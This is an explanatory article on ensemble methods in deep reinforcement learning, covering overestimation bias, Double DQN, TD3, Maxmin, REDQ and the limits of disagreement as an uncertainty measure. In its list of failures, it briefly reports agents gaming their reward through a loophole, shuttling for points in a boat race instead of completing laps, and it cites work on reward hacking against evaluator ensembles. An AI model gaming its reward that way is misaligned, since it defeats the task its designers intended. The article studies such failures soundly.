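# Ensemble methods as a source of robustness and safety in deep reinforcement learning

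## What ensembles are and which failures they are meant to prevent

In deep reinforcement learning, an ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that are trained separately for the same task and then combined or compared. Researchers have built ensembles of almost every learned part of an agent, including the networks that estimate how good an action is, predict what will happen next, choose the action, and score the result. Each use relies on the members making different mistakes. If they do, their average is steadier than any single member, and a wide spread among their outputs shows that some of them must be wrong on that input.

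### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and arrives in a new state. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the return from time t as a weighted sum of the rewards still to come:

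G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a mild reason to reach it sooner.

The value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The Q-function is more useful for choosing actions, because an agent with a good one only has to pick the available action with the highest value.

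Q-learning is a standard way to obtain such a function. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The algorithm then computes a target,

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, and it moves Q(s, a) some way towards y. Only r comes from observation. The rest of the target comes from the very function in training, so the learner corrects its guesses partly with other guesses. In a small problem, where a table can hold one number for each state and action, this works. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a many-layered neural network, since no table could list every possible camera image, and then each correction for one state also shifts the estimates for others. Murphy describes the naive version as a network "chasing its own tail", and in bad cases the estimates grow without limit.

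Much of the work on ensembles uses one of three variants of reinforcement learning. An actor-critic method trains two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values that show in which direction to adjust the actor. This suits robots, because their motor commands vary continuously and there is no short list of actions to compare. A model-based method first learns a world model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. It then uses those predictions to plan or practise, so it needs less real experience. Offline learning works from a fixed dataset that some other policy recorded. The learner cannot try actions out, so if the dataset contains no examples of braking on ice, it cannot discover what happens.

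### How to combine the members

Separate training does not by itself make networks differ. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the recipe that many later ensembles follow: start each network from different random weights, show each one the whole dataset in a different random order, and average the predictions. Their default was five members. An older practice, bagging, gives each member its own random resample of the data, but in their experiments it made performance worse. (A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more data.)

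What the designer does with the outputs matters as much as how the members came about. Suppose five members estimate the Q-values of two actions, left and right:

| Action | Five members' estimates | Mean | Minimum | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10, 10, 11, 9, 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| Right | 30, 9, 8, 8, 5 | 12 | 5 | 9.1 | 2.9 |

An agent that acts on the mean goes right because of one member's estimates, whereas under a majority vote it goes left, by four to one. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) notes that a member with inflated estimates cannot outweigh the rest in a vote, because voting depends on which actions the members prefer and not on the size of their estimates. Rank voting keeps a little more information. With n actions, each member gives n − 1 points to its first choice, n − 2 to the next, and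 so on down to zero. Chourasia and Singla (2019) show in *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory* that several existing ensemble algorithms correspond to different rules for electing a committee.

The minimum also favours left here, 9 against 5. The lower confidence bound, which is the members' mean minus k times their standard deviation, favours left once k exceeds about 0.24. Both rules are pessimistic, because they act on a deliberately low estimate where the members disagree. They differ in how the designer controls the pessimism. Adding members can lower the minimum but never raise it, whereas the designer can set k higher or lower directly. Pessimism can also reduce the reward. If the first member is correct and going right really does earn 30, then the vote, the minimum and the lower bound all lose 20 points by choosing left.

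Finally, a designer can leave the choice of action alone and use the disagreement as a signal. An agent might respond to a standard deviation of 9.1 by stopping or asking a person. It can also respond by exploring. *Ensemble Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Song, Suganthan and colleagues (2023), describes a method that explores using an upper confidence bound, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean instead of subtracting it. Whether an ensemble makes an agent cautious therefore depends on the rule for using the disagreement.

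Disagreement among ensemble members is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge, rather than randomness in the world. For example, five members trained on a thousand tosses of a fair coin will all estimate the chance of heads at about one half, so they will agree closely even though nobody can predict the next toss. Members trained on the same experience can also share an error, so their agreement does not prove that they are accurate.

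### Robustness and safety

An agent is robust if it maintains its performance when conditions change or someone interferes. It is safe if it avoids outcomes someone has defined as unacceptable, regardless of its average reward. The two properties need separate measures, although people often mention them together.

Suppose an agent must cross a field with a lava lake in it. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step subtracts 1, and an episode that ends in the lava scores −50 in total. Agent A takes a 10-step path along the edge of the lake and falls in on 5% of trips. Agent B takes a 20-step detour and falls in on 1% of trips. A averages 35.5 points and B averages 29.2, so A is the better agent by average reward even though it falls in five times as often. A designer could make B's average higher by scoring a fall below about −208, but calculating that threshold requires already knowing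 how often each path ends in lava.

Real agents show the same split. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small grid-shaped test environments and trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on them. In one environment, a robot has to reach a goal on an island without touching the water, which would break it. Both algorithms solved the task, but each put the robot in the water more than 100 times during training. The environment supplied the distance to the nearest water at every step, but neither algorithm had a way to use it.

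Another environment from Leike and colleagues tests robustness by training an agent to cross a lava lake by a bridge, then moving the bridge one cell up or down. After a million training steps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 in the shifted version and A2C averaged −78.5, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 50. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. If anything, these averages overstate how well the agents did, because Leike and colleagues had dropped the worst quarter of the training runs.

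Safety and robustness have separate research traditions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes safe reinforcement learning as keeping the agent out of danger zones that experts have marked in advance, for instance by replacing a forbidden action with a harmless one. Work on robustness tries to preserve performance under disturbances, including many that nobody has listed in advance.

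### What can change between training and use

A moved bridge is one case of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions an agent trained in and those it meets later. The term covers a good deal, and writers use it loosely. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort shifts by the part of the interaction that changes, and name five such parts. For a delivery robot they might look like this:

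- The initial state changes: the robot starts its rounds from a different depot.
- The observations change: its camera fogs up, so the same street looks different.
- The implementation of the policy changes: a cheaper chip rounds the network's numbers more coarsely, and some actions come out differently.
- The dynamics change: on a wet road the same braking command takes longer to stop the robot.
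- The reward changes: its operator starts to pay for punctuality instead of speed.

Any of these can happen between training and deployment, or during deployment. Wibowo and colleagues exclude the well-known problem in which an offline learner comes to prefer actions that its dataset hardly covers. Many papers also call this distribution shift, but it comes from gaps in the data rather than a change in the world. The remedies can therefore differ, since a larger dataset fills those gaps but doesn't address a change such as the wet road.

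The list helps limit a robustness claim to the kind of change that was tested, such as wet roads. In published benchmarks and in their own gridworld experiments, Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of methods depended on which part changed, and no method came first in every case. None of the robustness studies they selected for comparison had tested a changed observation mechanism or a changed implementation.

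### Six failures

Researchers have proposed ensembles against the following failures.

- The maximum in the Q-learning target favours whichever action's estimate happens to err upwards, so the learner comes to expect more reward than it will get.
- An agent that plans inside a learned world model can settle on a course of action that pays only because the model is wrong there.
- An agent can master its training environments and still come to grief in new ones, as Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, found even for agents with perfect training performance.
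- The physics can differ from what the agent learned, typically when a policy trained in a simulator moves to a real machine.
- An attacker can add a small, carefully computed disturbance to the agent's input that makes it choose a bad action.
- An agent can collect reward through a loophole, as when the agents of Leike and colleagues shuttled back and forth for points in a boat race instead of completing laps.

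Inflated values, exploited models and gamed rewards all arise because an optimiser searches many options for the highest score and tends to settle on one whose score is too high. Attackers run this kind of search deliberately. By contrast, an agent encounters a slippery road or an unfamiliar building by accident. A small ensemble may therefore work well against accidental errors but badly against a search that continues until it finds a point where every member is wrong in the same direction.

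### How ensembles came into reinforcement learning

The idea is much older than neural networks. Song and colleagues trace it to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed that a group's vote can outperform the decisions of its individual members. In machine learning, it first took hold in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. Dietterich's *Ensemble methods in machine learning* (2000) gave three reasons why an ensemble might outperform a single classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes). First, when data is limited, many classifiers fit the examples equally well, and averaging them lowers the risk of picking a poor one. Second, training often gets stuck in a local optimum, but runs from different starting points get stuck in different ones, so an ensemble depends less on any one of them. Third, a combination of classifiers can sometimes represent a function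 that none of them could represent alone.

All three reasons concern accuracy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added the second use of ensembles, measuring a network's uncertainty. Their ensembles were more uncertain on inputs from datasets unlike the training data, roughly what one would want from an agent approaching a bridge that has moved. But their experiments tested prediction on fixed datasets, where errors don't affect later inputs, whereas an agent's mistakes lead it into new states.

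By then reinforcement learning had its own ensembles. In 2008, Wiering and Van Hasselt combined several different learning algorithms by voting. According to the history in *Group-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), Faußer and Schwenker followed in 2011 with an ensemble of policies from a single algorithm, and Osband and colleagues (2016) and Anschel and colleagues (2017) continued with that approach. Chourasia and Singla list the usual aims as stability, faster convergence and better exploration, so safety was not the main motive. Song and colleagues report improvements of up to 20% in task performance, a measure on which Agent A in the lava field would score well. The open question is which of the six failures ensembles reduce, by how much, and under what conditions.

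## What averaging and disagreement can reveal about error

A short calculation shows how much averaging reduces error when an ensemble's members make different errors. It also shows that disagreement between members measures the error that averaging cancels and doesn't reflect the error that remains.

### The error of the mean

Suppose the J members of an ensemble estimate Q-values for many state-action pairs, and each estimate is the true value plus an error. Assume that each member's errors have mean zero and variance σ² across these pairs, and that the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. If ρ is 0, the errors are uncorrelated on average, and if ρ is 1, all members make the same errors.

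The error of the ensemble's mean is the sum of the J errors divided by J. Squaring that sum produces J terms in which an error multiplies itself, each worth σ² on average. It also produces J(J − 1) terms in which two different members' errors multiply, worth ρσ² on average. Dividing by J² gives

variance of the mean's error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With unrelated errors the second term vanishes, and five members cut the variance to a fifth. With any positive correlation, extra members shrink the first term but push the second towards ρσ², where it stays. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of members,

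J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

which is how many members with unrelated errors would give an equally accurate mean. At ρ = 0.5, five members count as 1.7 and a hundred count as 1.98. No ensemble can count as more than 1/ρ, which here is 2. The formula is an old one from survey sampling, where five people from one household are less informative than five strangers.

Disagreement on one input is the variance of the members' outputs: subtract the mean from each output, square the differences and average them. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called this quantity, averaged over inputs, the ambiguity. Nobody needs to know the right answers to compute it. It fits into an identity that holds exactly on every input:

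average squared error of the members = squared error of the mean + disagreement.

In the earlier example, the five estimates for going right were 30, 9, 8, 8 and 5, with a mean of 12 and a variance of 82.8. If the true value is 10, the members' squared errors average 86.8 and the mean's squared error is 4. If the true value is 30, the members' squared errors average 406.8 and the mean's squared error is 324. The difference equals the variance in both cases, so averaging removes only the part of the error due to disagreement.

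Over many inputs the left side of the identity averages σ². Subtracting the variance of the mean's error leaves the expected disagreement, σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. For five members:

| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective number of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 σ² | 0.8 σ² | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 σ² | 0.4 σ² | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 σ² | 0.08 σ² | 1.1 |

Further down the table, the mean gets worse as the members seem to agree more. Someone who saw only the disagreement would trust the last ensemble most, although averaging barely reduced its error.

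The table holds σ² fixed, but σ² usually changes in practice. More data tends to shrink every member's errors, which lowers both the disagreement and the mean's error. If ρ were the same on all inputs, the mean's error variance would be a fixed multiple of the disagreement (1.5 times at ρ = 0.5, 11.5 times at ρ = 0.9). Disagreement would then correctly rank inputs by the mean's error variance, even if the multiple were unknown.

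The ranking can fail when ρ varies. Suppose a robot's five members have σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5 on familiar roads, but σ² = 4 and ρ = 0.9 on ice, because they all learned to brake on dry roads and extrapolate in the same way. Disagreement is 0.4 on familiar roads and 0.32 on ice, but the mean's error variance is 0.6 on familiar roads and 3.68 on ice.

Increasing disagreement among members can make an ensemble less accurate. Adding independent noise of variance τ² to each of five members raises the disagreement by 0.8τ², but it also raises the error variance of the mean by 0.2τ². Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, prove related decompositions for a wide range of error measures. They conclude that designers should trade diversity off against bias and variance instead of maximising it.

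### Why the outputs cannot reveal a shared error

A cleverer statistic than the variance would not help, and the proof takes only a few lines. Write member j's output on input x as

f_j(x) = q(x) + e_j(x),

where q is the truth and e_j is the member's error. Now choose any function h. Suppose that the truth were q(x) + h(x) instead, and that every member's error were e_j(x) − h(x). The two changes cancel, so every member's output stays exactly as it was. The members' distances from their mean stay the same too. But the error of the mean has changed by h(x), which can be as large as one likes. The two situations produce identical outputs, so no calculation on the outputs can tell them apart.

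Afrin and Shihab prove this for reward models, with the extra condition that h averages zero so that the errors still average zero. The same argument applies to Q-values and predicted states. In the earlier example, the five estimates for going left were 10, 10, 11, 9 and 10. Their mean is exactly right if going left earns 10 and wrong by 60 if it ends in lava at −50, but the disagreement is 0.4 in both cases. The correlation ρ can't be calculated from the estimates alone either, because it describes their errors, and calculating an error requires the true value.

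Measuring the error that all members of an ensemble share requires either outside information, such as the returns an agent actually collects, or an assumption about how the errors arise. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in an outside check looks exactly like shared error, so checking against returns from lucky and unlucky episodes can make the shared error look larger than it is. They also bound how far a search over many candidates can exploit the errors that remain after averaging, a result that matters most for reward models.

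### Why taking the minimum is pessimistic

Taking the minimum does roughly the same as using a lower confidence bound, except that the number of members sets the multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose N estimates are independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use this approximation:

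expected minimum ≈ m − Φ⁻¹((N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1)) × s.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a Gaussian distribution lies. The multiple is about 0.60 for 2 members, 1.56 for 10 and 3.03 for 500. It grows roughly as √(2 log N), as *UNIQ* (2026) notes, which is so slow that going from 10 members to 500 doesn't quite double the pessimism.

The approximation assumes that the estimates follow a bell curve. For five members, the multiple is about 1.19, which gives a predicted minimum of 9.2 for going left and about 1.2 for going right. The actual minimums are 9 and 5. Most of the spread for going right comes from the single estimate of 30, which raises the standard deviation but doesn't affect the minimum. Unlike the minimum, a lower confidence bound therefore penalises an action for one surprisingly high estimate.

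An and colleagues trained ten Q-functions on a fixed dataset from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and measured the penalty as the gap between the members' mean and their minimum. Throughout training, the gap was much larger for random actions than for actions chosen by the policy that had recorded the data, and adding members widened this difference. On this dataset, then, taking the minimum discouraged actions that were poorly represented in the data.

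However, the minimum is pessimistic relative to the members' mean, which may itself be far too high. Each member's error can be split into a shared part and a private part. The shared part moves all the estimates by the same amount, so only the private part lowers the minimum below the mean. With ten members whose errors are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1, the minimum lies about 1.56 below the mean. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the private part has a standard deviation of only 0.32, and the minimum lies about 0.49 below the mean. The shared part, with a standard deviation of 0.95, remains in the minimum. This is one reason An and colleagues also added a training term that pushes the members apart.

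### How designers make members differ

The simplest method, from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, trains each member from different random starting weights and with a different order of examples. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) points out that in linear regression this can produce no spread among the members. The usual training objective there has a single lowest point, so every member ends up at the same solution wherever it starts. Deep networks have many solutions that fit the data about equally well, so their members do differ, and in the paper's experiments such ensembles improved on a single network. But the method does not ensure that members differ where data is missing.

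Bootstrapping, the resampling used in bagging, changes the data instead, by training each member on n random draws, with replacement, from the n examples. The spread then shows how much the predictions depend on which examples happened to be in the dataset.

In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) compare ensemble methods on eleven points on a line between −1 and 1. The first ten have the value 0 and the last has the value 5. When the members of an ensemble differ only in their starting weights, they fit all eleven points and their predictions barely differ anywhere, even far outside the data. In a bootstrapped ensemble, predictions differ widely to the right because some members saw the 5 and others did not. They barely differ to the left, where every resample contains only zeros. Similarly, if an agent has only ever received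 zero reward, every member of its ensemble can learn to predict zero everywhere, regardless of resampling.

Their remedy is a randomized prior function. Each member is the sum of two networks, one trainable and one fixed at its random starting weights. Training adjusts the first network until the sum fits the data. Suppose the fixed networks of two members output 3 and −2 in a state whose observed value is 0. The trainable networks then learn to output −3 and 2, so both sums are 0. In a state the agent has never visited, the fixed networks might output 4 and −1, and the trainable networks have no data there for learning to cancel these numbers. The sums usually differ in such a state, although the size of the difference also depends on how the trainable networks generalise.

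In one special case the result is exactly right. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a distribution over possible models before any data, and updates it to a posterior, which describes what remains uncertain afterwards. For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that a simple procedure draws a sample from the posterior:

1. Draw a random model from the prior and freeze it.
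2. Add fresh random noise, of the same size as the noise in the data, to every target.
3. Fit a second model so that the sum of the two matches the noisy targets, with a penalty on large weights.

Each repetition produces one member, and the spread across many members matches the posterior's spread. For deep networks this is only an analogy, but experiments suggest it is useful. In one set of problems, an agent got a reward only if it moved in the right direction at every step, for up to 60 steps. With 20 members, only the ensemble with prior functions handled the long problems. It was also the only one of four methods tested to ever earn a positive score on a task of swinging a pole upright, where moving the cart reduces the reward. These experiments test exploration, so they show that the members differed usefully in unvisited states, but not that the size of the spread was correct. The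 designer must also choose the scale of the fixed networks' outputs. In the pole task, small priors let the agent settle for standing still, while the influence of large priors took longer to fade.

*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* gives a theoretical guarantee that a related scheme's uncertainty estimates never fall below those of a hypothetical Bayesian learner and shrink to zero as data accumulates. The estimates can still be overconfident if that learner's prior is wrong. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that adding bootstrapping to prior functions helps little if the signal-to-noise ratio is the same for all inputs and the designer has tuned the priors, but can help a good deal if some inputs are much noisier than others.

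### Where reinforcement learning differs

Members of a value ensemble can also differ because each can learn from its own targets. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) built an ensemble version of DQN, a deep form of Q-learning. To save computation, they used one shared network with ten separate output branches, called heads, which made the ensemble somewhat less diverse. Each piece of experience carried flags that determined which heads trained on it. On Atari games, the share of experience each head received made little difference to performance, so they gave every head all the data, with no bootstrap sampling. The heads still learned distinct policies.

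Their main explanation is that each head computes its targets from its own earlier estimates, so small initial differences can grow. Suppose state A always leads to state B with no reward, and three heads value B at 4, 10 and 16. Ignoring the discount, heads with their own targets also learn 4, 10 and 16 for A, so the uncertainty about B carries back to A. If all three train towards their mean instead, they all learn 10 for A, and their disagreement about A disappears even though training has added no information about it.

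Osband and colleagues also suggested that an agent could use the heads' votes to recognise actions it understands poorly. Their evidence was a video in which the heads agreed at crucial moments and varied at less important ones. This video is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the heads disagreed when they were wrong.

### When disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty

Jain and Bates (2025) make the best theoretical case for plain deep ensembles in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They prove that, with enough data, the spread of a bootstrapped ensemble matches a standard Bayesian measure of epistemic uncertainty. They then split that spread into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of examples. The resampling part was 11% as large as the seed part on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images,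 and 30% and 37% as large on two other big datasets. A plain ensemble, which varies only the seed, tracked the seed part closely. This suggests that it captures most of the uncertainty with a fraction of the computation. The exception was a set of 900 images of skin lesions, where the resampling part was 66% as large. Plain ensembles may therefore miss the most uncertainty when data is scarcest, which would be a problem, though the four tasks also differ in other ways.

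The proof also assumes that the model can represent the truth exactly, which Jain and Bates concede is doubtful for deep networks. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) challenge this assumption in *Position*. They trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates quickly at its left end, where the data contains almost no noise. The members all smoothed over the oscillations in the same way, so their disagreement there was low, and the error inflated the ensemble's estimate of the noise instead. They also trained networks on 20 fresh datasets with 10 seeds each. The variance across all these networks exceeded the disagreement within both plain and bootstrapped ensembles. Both groups accept that a plain ensemble captures the effect of the seed, but they differ over whether the other sources of error are small enough to ignore. Jain and Bates can treat them as small partly because their assumptions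 exclude bias.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found little disagreement within ensembles of networks that process graphs, such as maps of linked traffic sensors. Members with independent starting weights converged to very similar predictions, which remained similar under distribution shift even as their errors grew.

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the disagreement between two critics early in training with the differences between ten separate training runs. Across 18 simulated control tasks, the critics' disagreement accounted for 77% of the variation in the differences between runs. Two critics can therefore replace many compute-intensive runs for estimating how much luck in training matters. But neither measurement detects an error that the critics or the runs share, so this result doesn't show whether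 the runs were right.

Disagreement is thus a reasonable measure of epistemic uncertainty if the members remain free to differ where data is missing, their shared bias is small, and their errors do not become more correlated on unfamiliar inputs. Designers can meet the first condition with prior functions, but the other two need outside evidence. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an ensemble's uncertainty estimate as a lower bound and measuring bias separately on held-out data. Krogh and Vedelsby had already proposed combining disagreement with held-out data in 1994. Subtracting the members' disagreement from their average squared error on that data gives the squared error of their mean prediction. An agent can do something similar with the returns it observes, but only for states like those it has visited. A driving agent on its first icy road has no such returns, so trusting the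 members' agreement means assuming that they have not all made the same mistake.

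## Value ensembles against overestimation and unstable training

A value ensemble can reduce overestimation only if its members make different errors. Researchers have built those differences into the Q-learning target in several ways, each of which works better the more independent the members are.

### How the maximum inflates values

Suppose a state has ten actions whose true values are all 0, and an agent's estimate of each is off by independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the Q-learning target uses the highest of the ten, which averages about 1.54. Economists call this overestimation the winner's curse, because the bidder who wins an auction is often the one who overestimated the prize most.

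Extra estimates can reduce overestimation in two ways. If the agent averages five independent estimates of each action before taking the maximum, the noise shrinks by a factor of √5 and the maximum averages about 0.69. Alternatively, the agent can choose the action with one set of estimates and score it with another. The chosen action probably had positive noise in the first set, but the noise in the second set is independent, so the score averages 0.

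If the errors in different sets have a correlation of ρ, a fraction ρ of the luck does carry over:

| Estimate of the best action's value (truth: 0) | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of one set | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Highest average of five sets | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| Choose with one set, score with another | 0 | 0.77 |

Estimation errors can cause the upward bias whether they come from noisy rewards, scarce data or an inflexible network. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) consider m equally good actions whose value estimates are right on average across the actions but have a mean squared error of C. They prove that the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever the source of the errors. For ten actions and C = 1, the overestimate is at least 1/3.

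The bias also spreads from state to state, because each target includes an estimate for the next state. Suppose the example describes the last state in a chain, and that every earlier state also has ten worthless actions with independent noise. If γ is 0.99, targets one step before the end are too high by 0.99 × 1.54, or about 1.52. Taking the maximum over the noisy estimates there adds another 1.54, so the error grows with each step back. Ten steps before the end, the targets are 14.6 too high, and in an endless chain the excess would approach 152.

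Overestimation can change an agent's choices because it is uneven. Raising every value by the same amount would have no effect on them. Anschel, Baram and Shimkin (2016) note in *Averaged-DQN* that the excess is larger where several actions have similar values and at the start of long trajectories. An agent can therefore head for a state only because that state's value is more inflated. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated values in all 49 Atari games they tested. The overestimation was slight in Pong, where DQN still played optimally, but in Asterix and Wizard of Wor the scores fell as the estimates rose sharply.

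### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010 for small problems with tables, works as follows:

1. Keep two Q-functions, A and B.
2. For each piece of experience, pick one of them at random to update, say A.
3. Find the action a* that A rates highest in the next state s′.
4. Move A towards the target r + γ Q_B(s′, a*), which uses B's estimate of that action.

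Double DQN, the deep version of double Q-learning by van Hasselt and colleagues, avoids training a second network. DQN already keeps a target network, an old copy of its Q-network that it refreshes every 10,000 steps so that the targets don't shift with every update. Double DQN chooses the action a* with the current network and scores it with the old copy. Across the 49 games, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester. Scores fell in some games, including Centipede, where the score dropped from 63% to 21%.

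A second test started each game from positions that a human expert had reached. Here the median was 88.4% for Double DQN and 47.5% for DQN. This is some evidence of robustness to different starting positions, but the test did not change the game itself.

Double DQN uses an old copy of the same network for its second estimate, which is a poor substitute for an independent one. Immediately after each refresh, the two networks are identical and Double DQN becomes ordinary Q-learning. Nagarajan, White and Machado returned to training two Q-functions in *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025). Their algorithm beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated less, even though its two Q-functions shared some layers.

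### Averaging copies of one network

Averaged-DQN keeps the maximum but applies it to an average:

y = r + γ max (1/K) Σ Q_k(s′, a′).

The K networks are the most recent copies of a single network, so this is an ensemble only in a loose sense. It needs more computation to evaluate the copies, but no extra training. Anschel and colleagues ran DQN and Averaged-DQN seven times each on three Atari games, with these average scores (standard deviations across runs in parentheses):

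| Game | DQN | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 245 (125) | 382 (20) | 382 (24) | – |
| Seaquest | 3,775 (1,576) | 5,740 (665) | 9,962 (1,947) | 10,475 (2,927) |
| Asterix | 196 (80) | 6,960 (999) | 8,008 (244) | 8,365 (619) |

Random play scores 210 on Asterix, so DQN had learned nothing useful by the end of training. Averaging prevented this and also lowered the value estimates, but it did not always make the runs more alike. On Seaquest, the spread between runs with 15 copies was nearly twice DQN's, although it was smaller relative to the score.

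Anschel and colleagues also compared Averaged-DQN with an ensemble of K separately trained networks. For a chain of states, they calculated that the ensemble divides the variance of the estimates by K and that averaging old copies reduces it further. The calculation assumes that successive copies have unrelated errors, which is doubtful because each copy continues training from the previous one's weights. In a small gridworld, averaging old copies led to less overestimation than the ensemble, but the ensemble required too much computation to test on Atari.

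Neither version can remove the bias completely, because the average of several upward biases is still biased upward, as Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Maxmin Q-learning*.

### Taking the minimum

Actor-critic methods also overestimate values, even without an explicit maximum over actions, because the actor moves towards actions the critic rates highly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved this under mild assumptions. In their tests on two simulated walking robots, the critic's estimates were clearly higher than the returns the robots actually collected.

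Double DQN's remedy barely helped here, because the actor changes slowly and the current and old critics are too similar. Two separately trained critics did better. But they learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates, so some overestimation remained. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore took the lower of the two estimates:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)),

where a′ is the action the actor would take in s′. Their algorithm, TD3, trains both critics towards this target and updates the actor less often than the critics. It outperformed the earlier methods they tested on every one of seven simulated control tasks.

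Taking the minimum can underestimate values instead. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer this error because the actor avoids actions with low estimates and so doesn't spread their errors, as it does when it favours actions with inflated estimates. They add that the minimum favours states whose values are less uncertain, "leading to safer policy updates". Safer here means less likely to disrupt learning, and their experiments measured only return.

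Lan and colleagues show that whether overestimation or underestimation does more harm depends on the task. In their example, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a state with eight actions, each of which gives an average reward of μ, with noise between −1 and 1. With μ = 0.1, left is better. Ordinary Q-learning learned this fastest because overestimation led it to the noisy state, while Double Q-learning undervalued that state and settled on a worse policy. With μ = −0.1, right is better, and Double Q-learning learned fastest.

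Their own algorithm, Maxmin Q-learning, lets the designer set the bias. It keeps N Q-functions, takes the lowest estimate of each action, and then takes the highest of these:

y = r + γ max min Q_i(s′, a′).

Lan and colleagues derive the bias for a simple case in which all actions are equally good and each error is uniform between −τ and τ. With ten actions, their formula gives a bias (before discounting) of 0.82τ for one Q-function, 0.46τ for two, almost exactly 0 for four and −0.40τ for eight. With two actions, two Q-functions underestimate slightly. Therefore, no single number of Q-functions is right for every task, or even for every state within a task.

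They also tested Maxmin on Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The reward for each step averaged −1, with random noise added. With little noise, the methods performed alike. When the noise had a standard deviation of 50, Q-learning and the averaging method failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps, while Maxmin was much more stable. This shows that Maxmin is robust to noisy rewards in a small problem, but not that it is robust to changes after training.

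### Larger ensembles of critics

*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (2021) introduced REDQ, which separates the number of critics from the amount of pessimism:

1. Start ten critics from different random weights.
2. For each update, draw two of them at random and put the lower estimate in the target.
3. Train all ten critics towards that target.
4. Repeat this many times for every step of real experience.

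The many updates extract more learning from each step, but they also increase overestimation, which the minimum counteracts. Adding critics to REDQ makes the average over pairs less dependent on any one critic. It doesn't steadily lower the target as it does in Maxmin, because REDQ compares only two critics at a time. On simulated robot tasks, REDQ's average bias stayed slightly below zero for most of training, and the bias varied much less across states and actions than with plain averaging. REDQ learned about as fast as MBPO, a leading model-based algorithm, without a world model. But it requires a lot of computation, so *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) aimed for a smaller ensemble that would work as well.

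*SUNRISE* (2020) uses an ensemble mainly outside the target calculation. The agent explores by acting on an upper confidence bound, and it gives less weight to updates whose targets are uncertain. A random mask determines which members learn from each piece of experience. In *Continuous Control with Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients*, Januszewski, Olko and colleagues (2021) found that this weighting could not replace TD3's minimum, because performance suffered without the minimum.

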